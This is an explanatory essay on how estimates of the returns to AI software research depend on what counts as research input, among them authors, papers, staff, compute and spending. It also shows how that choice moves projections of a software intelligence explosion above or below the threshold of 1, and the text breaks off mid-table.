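# Researchers or Organization: What Counts as the Input in Estimates of Returns to AI Software Research

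## What is the returns-to-research parameter, and what does it decide?

The returns to research effort, written r, is the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles for each doubling of the research input behind it. Economists have estimated it for crop yields, medicines and computer hardware. Forecasters now estimate it for AI software because it bears on what would happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. In the standard model, progress would then come faster and faster if r is above 1 and slow down if r is below 1.

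Estimating r requires a measure of research input, and the result depends on what that measure includes. Suppose a laboratory doubles its research staff over a year and its software becomes three times as efficient, so that a model of given ability needs a third of the computing power ("compute") it used to. Over the same year, the laboratory also opens a bigger cluster, its engineers clean up the training code so that fewer experiments crash, and its managers get quicker at dropping weak projects. An analyst who counts only people sees one doubling of input and about 1.6 doublings of efficiency, so r comes out at 1.6. An analyst who also counts the cluster and the code sees input more than double, and gets a lower r from the same year. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) list this problem first among the ways to mismeasure input, since someone who counts researchers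 can miss better equipment, ideas from neighboring fields, and the growing compute that experiments use.

### The Jones law of motion

Most estimates for AI start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy. Erdil and colleagues write it as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is software efficiency, which measures how little compute a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance, relative to a starting date. If A has gone from 1 to 4, the same performance now takes a quarter of the compute. The left side of the equation is the proportional growth rate of A, or the pace of progress. I is the research input, meaning whatever the analyst treats as producing that progress.

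The exponent λ determines how much the pace rises when input rises at a given moment. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. Below 1, doubling them raises the pace by less, because they get in each other's way. For example, two teams might run the same experiment, or one might wait for another. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only about 41%.

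The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find (Ord's "fishing-out effect"). Researchers tend to pick the easy improvements first, so each doubling of software efficiency, A, divides the same team's pace of improvement by 2^β. At β = 1, a laboratory that has doubled its software efficiency needs twice the effective effort to keep improving at the old rate.

The remaining parameter, θ, is a constant of proportionality. It absorbs everything that the analyst treats as unchanging and has not listed as an input, including the average researcher's ability, the quality of the tools, and how well the organization is managed. If any of these changed during the study period, the equation has no term for the change, so its effect ends up in the estimates of λ and β.

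### Getting r from two growth rates

Take a stretch of history in which A and I each grew at a constant rate, g_A and g_I. Economists call this a balanced growth path. The left side of the law is then just g_A, a constant, so the right side has to be constant too, and the growth of I^λ must exactly offset the shrinking of A^(−β). Taking logarithms of the right side and differentiating with respect to time removes θ, provided that θ really was constant, and leaves

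λ g_I − β g_A = 0, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

If software efficiency doubles every eight months while research input doubles every twelve, r is 1.5. This relation holds over the long run. Doubling the staff at first multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, but that gain shrinks as A rises, and β determines how quickly.

The formula needs only two growth rates, which are often the only data available, but it can go badly wrong when growth was not balanced. For the chess program Stockfish, which has an unusually detailed record, Erdil and colleagues got about 2.4 by dividing growth rates and about 0.83, on the other side of the threshold, by fitting the whole series. A single pair of growth rates also cannot separate λ from β. Erdil and colleagues say this takes at least four dated readings of A. Because most fields of AI offer only an average rate over several years, they also rely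 on prior assumptions about plausible values.

### Why the threshold is 1

So far, people have done the research. If AI systems did all of it, a software intelligence explosion might follow, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with the stock of compute held fixed. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They hold compute fixed because chips and data centers take years to build, whereas a laboratory can start using better software almost immediately. "Recursive self-improvement" is a looser term. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth.

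With compute fixed, a laboratory that halves the compute each AI researcher needs can run twice as many of them. Research input is then proportional to software efficiency, I = kA, where k depends on how much compute there is. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* makes the same substitution. Putting it into the Jones law gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ k^λ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace by 2^λ, and uses up easy ideas, which divides the pace by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, the pace rises and the next doubling takes less time than the last. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential.

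Forethought gives a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The first doubling takes two months, after which the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the pair takes three months, and if the one after that needs eighteen, four researchers take four and a half months, so progress slows. If the second doubling needs only three papers, the pair finishes in a month and a half, and if the requirement keeps growing by half each time, the doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

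Software progress can still be fast during a fizzle. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. The starting pace depends on θ and k, and r determines only whether it then rises or falls.

Above the threshold, the equation goes to infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and takes the date as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then. He also notes that a model in which A is efficiency describes a "labour explosion", where the number of researchers keeps growing but their ability stays the same. He regards this model as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

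### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

The most prominent recent use of the threshold is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion by both its cause and its size, as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its supplement calculates how quickly that could happen under full automation.

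They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of central estimates for three fields of AI research. Ho and Whitfill (2025) fitted those estimates in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, using counts of published papers. The ratio λ/β gives r of about 1.39, and the difference λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

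For the first doubling Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. A tenfold rise in pace needs log₂(10)/0.39, or roughly 8.5 doublings. They round up to nine and add the series:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, solved the same equation exactly and found that its solution reaches infinity at 19.00 months, so the tenfold mark comes only two months before the model stops giving meaningful results. If 4.5 months is the doubling time implied by today's growth rate, and not the actual length of the first doubling, the solution reaches infinity earlier, at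 16.65 months.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the assumptions. Chan and colleagues leave out limits on compute and data "for simplicity", so shortages of either never slow research in the projection. They also hold λ and β constant while A rises about 370-fold. They accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far off those limits are.

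The link I = kA is uncertain for the 4.5-month figure, which concerns the compute needed to train a model. It would be nearly true by definition if A measured the compute needed to run one. Better training makes systems more capable but doesn't increase their number, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to those capability gains, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the loop with an index of AI capability and reports almost no evidence on how much a more capable model raises research productivity. By its very rough calibration, acceleration sustains itself if each point on the index adds more than 15% to research productivity. Even a fourfold uplift from AI, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues think is very likely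 an overestimate, implies only 9% per point.

Another weakness of the projection is its assumption that each improvement feeds back at once. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, and the projected doubling time is already shorter than that by the third doubling. Li and colleagues show that any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it prevents growth from becoming infinite in finite time, though growth can still be faster than exponential. Ord uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the time to go around the loop shrinks toward zero.

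The assumption that progress starts at today's pace has the opposite effect. Chan and colleagues also estimate that a single frontier developer's compute could support an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top researchers, once expert-level systems cost no more to run than current ones. Based on a similar increase in the number of researchers, Forethought guesses that the initial doubling time would be a month or two.

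A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, the opposite of researchers stepping on each other's toes, and Ord's version of the law does not allow a λ above 1. The data hardly constrain λ, and in computer vision Erdil and colleagues' 90% interval runs from 0.29 to 6.0. This uncertainty matters because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference λ − β, not only on the ratio λ/β. If r stays at 1.386 but λ is 1, β becomes 0.72, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. The value of r is also uncertain, and for two of the three fields its 90% interval extends below 1, where no speed-up occurs.

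### The step from people to copies

The projection also assumes that exponents estimated from human research apply to research done by AI. λ and β come from a record of human research, in which I stood for people or for the papers they wrote. The substitution I = kA replaces those people with AI copies and keeps both exponents. Forethought acknowledges this and treats full automation as a special case of the same relation, in which AI systems do the work. That is why Eth and Davidson think researchers can estimate r before any such system exists.

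Ho and Whitfill are more cautious. They point out that Jones wrote his law for an economy in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and that forecasters now apply it to a workforce that might grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. Another difficulty is that the researchers in the historical data worked inside universities and companies, with clusters, code bases, managers and colleagues who remembered what had already failed, and at least some of these resources grew along with the headcount. An r fitted to that data measures the effect of adding people to institutions that were also changing, but the projection applies it to a workforce that grows by copying.

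## What have the published estimates counted as research input?

Published estimates of r have measured research input, I, with at least five different series: research spending divided by wages, software tests run per day, and the numbers of paper authors, papers, and company staff. None of the estimates includes a separate measure of management, tools or shared knowledge, though some series incidentally reflect part of these.

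### Spending divided by wages

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated r for the US economy as a whole. Their output measure was total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labor and more capital do not explain. For input, they divided total private and government investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, a stand-in for a researcher's wage. This gives a notional number of "effective researchers". Assuming λ = 1, they found a β of about 3.1 and so an r of about 0.32. Dividing productivity growth from 1948 to 2014 (1.41% a year) by growth in research input over the same period (5.15% a year) gives an r of 0.27.

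Erdil and colleagues refitted the Jones law to the same data and got a similar r, 0.245. But they could not reject the hypothesis that research input has no effect on the pace of progress (λ = 0). Letting λ vary fit the data better than holding it at zero, but if research input had no effect, chance alone would produce an improvement that large about 13% of the time. When they repeated the fit on 100 bootstrap samples, λ was negative in six of them, which would mean that more research slows progress.

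Since r is λ/β, r is zero if λ is zero. Dividing growth rates can't show that λ is zero, because it gives a positive number for any two series that both rose. Any other series that grew by 5.15% a year after 1948 would also give 0.27.

The test doesn't show that research had no effect. The best-fitting λ is 1.33, and the test could easily miss an effect because productivity and research input rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. As a result, the 67 annual observations provide about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would. Assuming λ is positive, the estimate of r is fairly precise, at 0.251 with a standard error of 0.056. Erdil and colleagues argue that this assumption needs support from outside the data.

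If 67 years of data are not enough to distinguish a reasonable research series from no series at all, they are also not enough to determine whether spending, headcount, or headcount combined with organization is the best measure of input. Erdil and colleagues had hoped to use the data to choose the input, but concluded that this is often futile. In practice, analysts choose it based on their prior judgement.

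### Tests on a shared platform

The data are much better for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform called Fishtest, which publishes the number of tests completed each day. Erdil and colleagues used that number as research input. They measured output by converting 255 dated measurements of the engine's playing strength into software efficiency, using the project's own data on how much strength a faster computer adds. About 99 points of Elo, the standard chess rating, count as a doubling of efficiency.

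Fitting the whole series gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15 on r, so r is clearly above zero but not clearly below 1. This time they could reject λ = 0 (p = 0.004). They also fitted the law to the first 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The observed history was about 16 times as probable under the version with research input as under the version without it, which they describe as a slight advantage.

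The much higher figure of 2.4 comes from dividing efficiency growth of 55% a year by test growth of 23%. This division can be reliable even when growth is unbalanced if λ is large, but here λ was small. Under the fitted exponents, tests growing at 23% a year would eventually sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year (0.825 × 23%). Stockfish was improving almost three times as fast as that. Under the fitted law, this pace is temporary and reflects easy improvements that were still available, whereas dividing the growth rates amounts to assuming that it is permanent.

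The input in this case is the number of tests per day, not people. Tests per day rise when more programmers submit changes, but also when more machines join the platform or better testing software gets through the queue faster. A λ of 0.39 therefore means that doubling the number of tests raises the pace of progress by about 31%. It does not measure the effect of doubling the number of programmers. If the number of programmers had grown half as fast as the number of tests, dividing growth rates would have given 4.8 per doubling of programmers for the same engine over the same years.

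So only one software field has data that themselves show an effect of research input, and in that field the input already combines labor, computing power and infrastructure. Even there, the evidence that input causes progress is incomplete, because contributors may run more tests when they have promising ideas for the engine, in which case progress is partly driving input. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this but didn't find one, and they say the bias could go in either direction.

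### Authors and papers

For their four remaining fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of software progress over several years:

- In computer vision, efficiency doubled every 9 months from 2012 to 2022.
- In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, the efficiency with which they use training data doubled every 11 months from 2015 to 2019.
- For SAT solvers, programs that check whether a logical formula can be true, they used a doubling time of two years from 1997 to 2018. They inferred this from a statement in one paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the two-year doubling of Moore's law.
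- Linear programming software, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, became nine times as efficient in 20 years, a doubling time of 6.3 years.

The input in all four cases is the number of unique authors with papers on the subject in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work. For computer vision, for example, the input is the number of people with a paper that OpenAlex tags as both "computer vision" and "deep learning".

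For these fields they used Bayesian inference, starting from a very wide prior that gave r a 90% chance of lying between about 0.03 and 37 and updating it on each field's single data point. The median r was 1.44 for vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning, 3.54 for SAT solvers and 1.08 for linear programming. In their prior, balanced growth is the typical case, which helps explain why most of these medians are close to the simple ratio of growth rates.

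The figure for SAT solvers is high because the field's author count grew slowly. Multiplying the growth-rate ratio by the doubling time of efficiency gives the doubling time of the author count, which is about 13 months for vision, 18 months for reinforcement learning, and 8.3 years for SAT solvers. Solvers therefore get an r more than twice as high as vision systems, even though they improved much more slowly. This could mean that solver research has unusually good returns, or equally that solvers benefited from work by people who never published under that tag.

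Later work describes these data inconsistently. Forethought calls the vision input the number of researchers in the field, but it is a count of authors. Ho and Whitfill say they follow the approach of earlier work, but they counted papers. Their estimates are 1.26 for vision (90% interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes them among the published estimates it compares with a new one. For vision, Ho and Whitfill used the same two OpenAlex tags as Erdil and colleagues, whose median estimate was 1.44. If the number of papers grew faster than the number of authors, that would explain at least some of the gap, although the two analyses may differ in other ways too.

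Ho and Whitfill prefer to count papers because more productive researchers publish more. But a bigger cluster or better code can also increase how much a researcher publishes. Counting papers treats that improvement as extra input, which lowers r, while counting authors leaves it out, which keeps r higher. Papers are also partly an output of research, so using them as the input blurs the distinction between input and output that the Jones law depends on. Both counts exclude engineers whose employers publish nothing, and both give a student with one paper the same weight as a professor with one paper.

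### Forethought's adjustments to the vision figure

Forethought's range is a judgement based on several of these estimates. Eth and Davidson start from the author-based results and the Stockfish figure, and add a rough calculation for algorithms in general. In a survey of many kinds of algorithms, the median one improved by 28% a year on large problems. For input, they looked at US programming jobs, which grew about twelvefold from 1970 to 2014, and at computer science degrees, which grew 20- to 25-fold. From these they estimate that input grew roughly 7% a year, which makes r about 4. They advise being especially skeptical of this estimate, which seems right, since most people with programming jobs or computer science degrees don't do research on algorithms.

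They then make two upward adjustments, each by up to a factor of two. The first covers improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, and the second covers new capabilities that efficiency measures miss. The resulting range is about 1 to 4. Because the historical gains came while computing power was growing, they cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where it stays fixed.

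Davidson and Thomas Houlden work through similar adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with the vision estimate, rounded to 1.4, and describe its input as the "researcher population".

1. They double it to 2.8, because a laboratory can spend a gain in training efficiency on a more capable model, which they judge to be worth more than extra copies of the old one.
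2. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run.
3. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing.
4. They lower it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that appear at each new scale of hardware. The size of this cut comes from an OpenAI study that held performance fixed and found vision efficiency doubling every 16 months instead of every 9.
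5. They subtract 0.5 because returns should worsen as software gets closer to its limits, and end with a median of 1.2.

The lower bound, 0.4, is the median divided by three, and the upper bound, 3.6, is the median multiplied by three. The final figure is close to the starting one only because the adjustments nearly cancel out. The first two adjustments multiply r by almost three, and the other three together reduce the result by 70%.

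The chain's result also depends on its starting point. Starting from Ho and Whitfill's 1.26 for the same field and applying the same proportional changes gives about 1.1. Only the third step corrects for an input missing from the author count, namely compute. Davidson and Houlden make no similar correction for tools or management, which may also have improved between 2012 and 2022.

### Staff at the leading companies

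Tadepalli estimates the return, r, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of staff at frontier AI companies. This is a headcount-fitted return, with staff as the only input. OpenAI's staff has grown by 0.85 log points a year since late 2022, or about 2.3-fold a year, and a broader count of laboratory headcount gives 0.88. (A log point is a unit of continuous growth, and 0.69 log points make one doubling.) Tadepalli uses 0.86 for staff growth and 0.92 for efficiency growth, so r is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. A simulation that varies both numbers gives a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, with 56% of the draws above 1.

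The two growth rates describe different groups of people. Half the weight in the 0.92 comes from the fall in the price of running openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025. The other half comes from three studies that begin in 2012 and cover language models and image recognition in general. Many of the people behind those gains never worked at a frontier company. The staff figures also include employees who do no research. Tadepalli mentions an alternative rate of 110% a year for software researchers alone, which another group of economists derived by calibrating a model. Using it would raise r to about 1.24.

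Tadepalli and Forethought both interpret r as the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of cumulative research, but the ratio above uses growth in current headcount. Cumulative research and headcount grow at the same rate only if headcount has been growing at a steady rate for a long time. If a company employs 100 researchers for ten years and then doubles to 200 during the eleventh, its headcount has doubled, but its cumulative input has risen by only about 15%, from 1,000 researcher-years to roughly 1,150. AI companies began hiring very quickly after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so their cumulative input may have grown more slowly than their headcount. In that case, dividing by headcount growth understates the return per doubling of cumulative research.

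| Estimate | Input counted | Output | Method | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, US economy | Research spending divided by wages | Total factor productivity | Fall in research productivity, assuming λ = 1 | 0.32 | – |
| Erdil and colleagues, US economy | Same series | Same series | Maximum likelihood | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if λ > 0 |
| Erdil and colleagues, Stockfish | Tests per day | Efficiency implied by chess rating | Maximum likelihood | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
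| Erdil and colleagues, computer vision | Unique authors | Training efficiency | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Unique authors | Data efficiency | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues, SAT solvers | Unique authors | Solver efficiency | Bayesian, one growth rate | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues, linear programming | Unique authors | Solver efficiency | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |
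| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | Papers | Training efficiency | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Papers | Training efficiency | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Forethought, Eth and Davidson | Mixed: authors, chess tests, jobs and degrees | Mixed | Judgement | – | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed compute |
| Forethought, Davidson and Houlden | Unique authors in vision | Training efficiency, then adjusted | Five adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 (judgement) |
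| Tadepalli, frontier companies | Company staff | Compute needed for fixed performance | Ratio of growth rates | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

### Whose work belongs in the count

An analyst who counts people as the input must also decide which people to count. For chess engines, Erdil and colleagues note, the input could be the few people working on the best engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts with almost no one. This faster growth makes the estimate of r lower than it would be with the broad group, even though the software is the same.

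Which researchers are counted, and how they are weighted, can change r substantially. In a hypothetical year, frontier companies double their research staff from 1,000 to 2,000, academia grows from 10,000 researchers to 11,000, and software efficiency doubles. Counting only company researchers gives an r of 1. Counting everyone equally gives about 4.1, because the total has grown by only 18%. If one company researcher contributes as much as ten academics, r is about 1.6. None of the estimates in the table includes such a weight.

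Ideas cross these boundaries. Ho and Whitfill point out that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses "residual connections", a technique that draws heavily on computer vision research. Their language-model estimate leaves that research out because it counts only papers tagged as both natural language processing and deep learning. Adding every vision paper would bring in much research unrelated to language models, and they see no clear way to adjust for this. Their second estimate has the same problem because it uses OpenAI's staff and compute but omits the academic research that OpenAI builds on.

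They suspect that the true r is higher than the narrow counts suggest, since staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in academia than in companies. But they also note that ideas from outside the big laboratories may be much less useful, because nobody knows whether those ideas will work at the scale of a frontier model. If so, the narrow count is closer to the truth. It is also unclear which researchers the vision estimates should count. Deep learning was a small part of computer vision in 2012, and some of the rapid growth in authors probably came from vision researchers who switched to it. A count of all vision researchers would have grown more slowly and given a higher r.

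Bloom and colleagues had this problem with a much older technology. They wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases, but electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it. They couldn't construct a research series that covered all of this work, so they dropped the case. Forecasters of AI software can't pick an easier technology, and they have used incomplete series.

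Tadepalli is the only one of these sources to calculate how much the uncertainty about input matters. Knowing the growth of research input exactly would remove 11% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs in the model, compared with 45% for the growth of efficiency. Tadepalli therefore recommends prioritizing better measurement of efficiency.

These percentages depend on the range assumed for each quantity. Efficiency growth ranges from 0.42 to 2.02, a factor of almost five, while input growth ranges only from 0.64 to 1.15, a factor of 1.8. The upper end of the input range is Ho and Whitfill's combined growth rate for staff and compute, so it tests a different definition of input. It lowers r to 0.80. The lower end, which raises r to 1.44, does not test another definition, because Tadepalli set it by mirroring the upper end around the central value. The range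 therefore allows for compute as a second input, but not for organizational capability or a wider field.

Counting staff across the whole sector would make a much bigger difference. Tadepalli notes that the sector's research and engineering staff grows by about 23% a year, but doesn't use this figure in the simulation. Dividing the same efficiency growth by it gives an r of about 4.4, four times the headline estimate. That is probably too high, since it gives every engineer in the sector the same weight as a researcher at a frontier company. But if the simulation's range for input growth were wide enough to include 23%, input growth would account for more than 11% of the uncertainty.

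## Does it matter whether the input is counted in people or in money?

It matters a great deal. For OpenAI since late 2022, dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of staff gives a return of about 1.3. Counting staff and compute together gives slightly less than 1. But in a software intelligence explosion, a laboratory would gain researchers without gaining compute, and on the same data, the return to adding researchers alone is about 0.3.

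### What a headcount and a budget measure

A headcount leaves out compute, so anything researchers achieve with extra chips raises the estimated return to people. Other kinds of research have this problem too. According to *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (2024), non-labor inputs in US R&D have grown much faster than the research workforce, and their growth accounts for at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s.

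A budget covers compute as well as people, but an analyst has to adjust it for price changes before using it to measure the quantity of research. Bloom and colleagues used a wage as the price index, which is reasonable when most of the budget goes to people. A wage index is a poor choice for an AI laboratory, which spends heavily on compute, because wages tend to rise while the price of a given amount of computation falls quickly.

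Suppose a laboratory spends $50 million on researchers and $50 million on compute. A year later, it spends twice as much on each, salaries have risen 10%, and the price of compute has fallen 30%. Dividing the whole budget by the wage gives a 1.82-fold increase in research input (2/1.1). That is correct for researchers, but the laboratory now has 2.86 times as much compute (2/0.7). If the two inputs matter equally, research input grew about 2.28-fold, the geometric mean. If software efficiency tripled over the year, r is 1.84 when the whole budget is divided by the wage and 1.33 when each input is adjusted for its own price.

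*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the general rule that growth in research input equals growth in spending minus growth in input prices, with each price weighted by its share of the budget. No existing price index fits AI research, so Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues would like laboratories to construct one and publish it with their total R&D spending.

### If new researchers are less able

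A headcount also gives later recruits the same weight as earlier ones, although a field that expands quickly may run out of its most able candidates. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) used a model to estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. In an updated version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) put the fall at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021.

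The model uses earnings as a proxy for ability. Researchers who left for other work earned about 8% less than those who stayed, while graduates who moved into research earned almost 20% more than those who stayed in other jobs. This suggests that the researchers closest to leaving are less able than the average researcher. Most of the estimated decline comes from education, though. The share of the workforce with a degree rose from about 10% to 37%, and graduates' earnings became more unequal, which would be expected if colleges were admitting people with a wider range of ability. The model relies on the strong assumption that this kind of selection caused all of the extra inequality.

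Patent data give some independent support. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s collected about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for patent year. Ekerdt and Wu caution that differences in experience could explain some of this gap.

If headcount quadruples while average ability halves, the ability-adjusted workforce only doubles. Input has then doubled once instead of twice, so the estimated r is twice as high. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, correcting for the decline in ability makes predicted long-run economic growth 1.85 times as high. Ignoring a fall in ability therefore makes the return to headcount look too low, whereas leaving out compute makes it look too high.

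Measuring input in money doesn't automatically account for a fall in researchers' average ability. Dividing a wage bill by the average wage of the people who earned it gives the headcount again, so a fall in ability, which lowers both the bill and the average, cancels out. Bloom and colleagues divided by the wages of graduates in general, but most of the estimated decline also affects those graduates, so much of it should still cancel out. Indeed, Ekerdt and Wu found that their own count of researchers and Bloom and colleagues' series have followed similar paths since 1960. To capture the decline, an analyst would need to divide by the wage of a researcher of constant ability.

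It is unclear whether any of this applies to frontier AI companies. A national expansion of college education explains most of the US decline, but these companies hire from a small, very well-paid group. A company that has become rich and famous may even attract better researchers than it did when it was founded.

### Three returns from the same data

Suppose that research input combines researchers and experimental compute in the Cobb–Douglas form, a common starting point in economics:

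I = L^a K^c, with a + c = 1

The exponents are elasticities. If a is 0.33, hiring 1% more researchers raises research input by 0.33%, and a laboratory needs 1% more of both inputs to raise it by 1%. Growth rates combine with the same weights, so on a balanced growth path the return to doubling both inputs is

r = g_A / (a g_L + c g_K)

An analyst who has only staff numbers divides g_A by g_L instead. Since g_A equals r(a g_L + c g_K), this ratio is

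headcount-fitted return = g_A / g_L = r (a + c g_K/g_L)

If compute has grown faster than staff, the term in brackets is above 1, and the return fitted to headcount is higher than r because the analyst has attributed the effect of the extra compute to people.

Now hold compute fixed. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies research input by 2^a instead of 2, so

labor-only return = a r

The headcount-fitted return is the gain in efficiency per doubling of staff while compute keeps growing as it did in the past, whereas the labor-only return is the gain per doubling of researchers when compute does not grow. With compute fixed and AI systems doing the research, L is proportional to A, so under the Jones law the pace of progress is proportional to A^(aλ−β). Progress therefore speeds up only if aλ is larger than β, which requires a labor-only return above 1.

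Ho and Whitfill published the figures needed to compare the returns for OpenAI. They put annual growth, in log points, at 1.1 for software efficiency (a tripling), 0.85 for staff (2.3-fold) and 1.3 for compute (3.7-fold), with a compute elasticity of 0.67. Research input then grew by 0.33 × 0.85 + 0.67 × 1.3 = 1.15 log points a year, and the returns are:

- headcount-fitted: 1.1 / 0.85 = 1.29
- all inputs: 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96
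- labor-only: 0.33 × 0.96 = 0.32

The headcount-fitted return of 1.29 is four times the labor-only return, and the two are on opposite sides of the threshold. Multiplying a headcount-fitted return by labor's elasticity only partly corrects it. Here the result is 0.43, still about a third too high, because the 1.29 includes the effect of past growth in compute. Tadepalli's headcount-fitted estimate of 1.07 becomes a labor-only return of about 0.26 if compute at frontier companies grew as fast as OpenAI's and the same elasticity applies.

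Ho and Whitfill make the same correction to their estimates from published papers. They treat the number of papers as a measure of all research input, including compute, so they only need to multiply the estimates by labor's elasticity. This lowers the central estimate from 1.26 to 0.42 for vision and from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models. Estimates based on author counts would need a bigger cut wherever compute per author was growing. Davidson and Houlden, who started from author counts, cut their estimate by only a quarter to account for experimental compute, then made a separate cut for hardware scale.

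Ho and Whitfill estimated OpenAI's compute growth from the company's annual spending on compute. If they made no correction for falling prices, the amount of computation grew faster than the estimated 3.7-fold a year. If prices fell by 30% a year, for instance, the all-input return would be 0.79 and the labor-only return 0.26. The headcount-fitted return would still be 1.29, since it does not depend on compute.

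### Where the compute share comes from

No one has measured how much OpenAI's research output would rise with 1% more compute. Ho and Whitfill used compute's share of research spending as a stand-in. In 2024 OpenAI's budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share was 59%. Restricting the salaries to research staff, adding their equity and including a broader set of R&D costs raises the share to about 75%. The 0.67 is the average of these two shares.

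The all-input return changes little across this range, from 0.99 with a share of 59% to 0.93 with a share of 75%. The labor-only return falls more, from 0.40 to 0.23. With these growth rates, it would reach 1 only if compute's elasticity were below about 0.16.

A cost share equals an elasticity if the company produces its research at the lowest possible cost. Suppose another million dollars of compute would add more to research than another million dollars of salaries. The company could then get more research from the same budget by moving money from salaries to compute, and it should continue until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount. At that point, an input that takes up 67% of the budget has an elasticity of 0.67, provided that doubling both compute and researchers doubles research input. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues show that assuming this last condition doesn't restrict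 the model, because research input is an index without natural units and λ can absorb any economies or diseconomies of scale.

The cost-minimizing condition is less plausible for an AI laboratory in 2024. If OpenAI wanted more chips at the going price and couldn't get them, another dollar of compute was worth more than another dollar of salaries, and compute's elasticity was higher than its cost share. If good researchers were the scarce input, labor's elasticity was higher than its cost share. Managers may also have misjudged the value of each input, in which case, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues argue, the shares still show what the company believed that value to be. The calculation also attributes all research output to people and compute, and none to a third input, organizational capability.

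Even a correct budget share applies only to the current mix of researchers and compute. Cobb–Douglas assumes that the elasticities are the same at any ratio of the two, but OpenAI's 2024 budget can't show whether that holds for a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips.

### A rival set of numbers

Some forecasters prefer a compute elasticity of 0.4 and assume that research labor grows only 1.6-fold a year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in compute and 3.5-fold growth in efficiency, these values give much higher returns:

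| | Ho and Whitfill | Rival values |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency per year | 3.0-fold | 3.5-fold |
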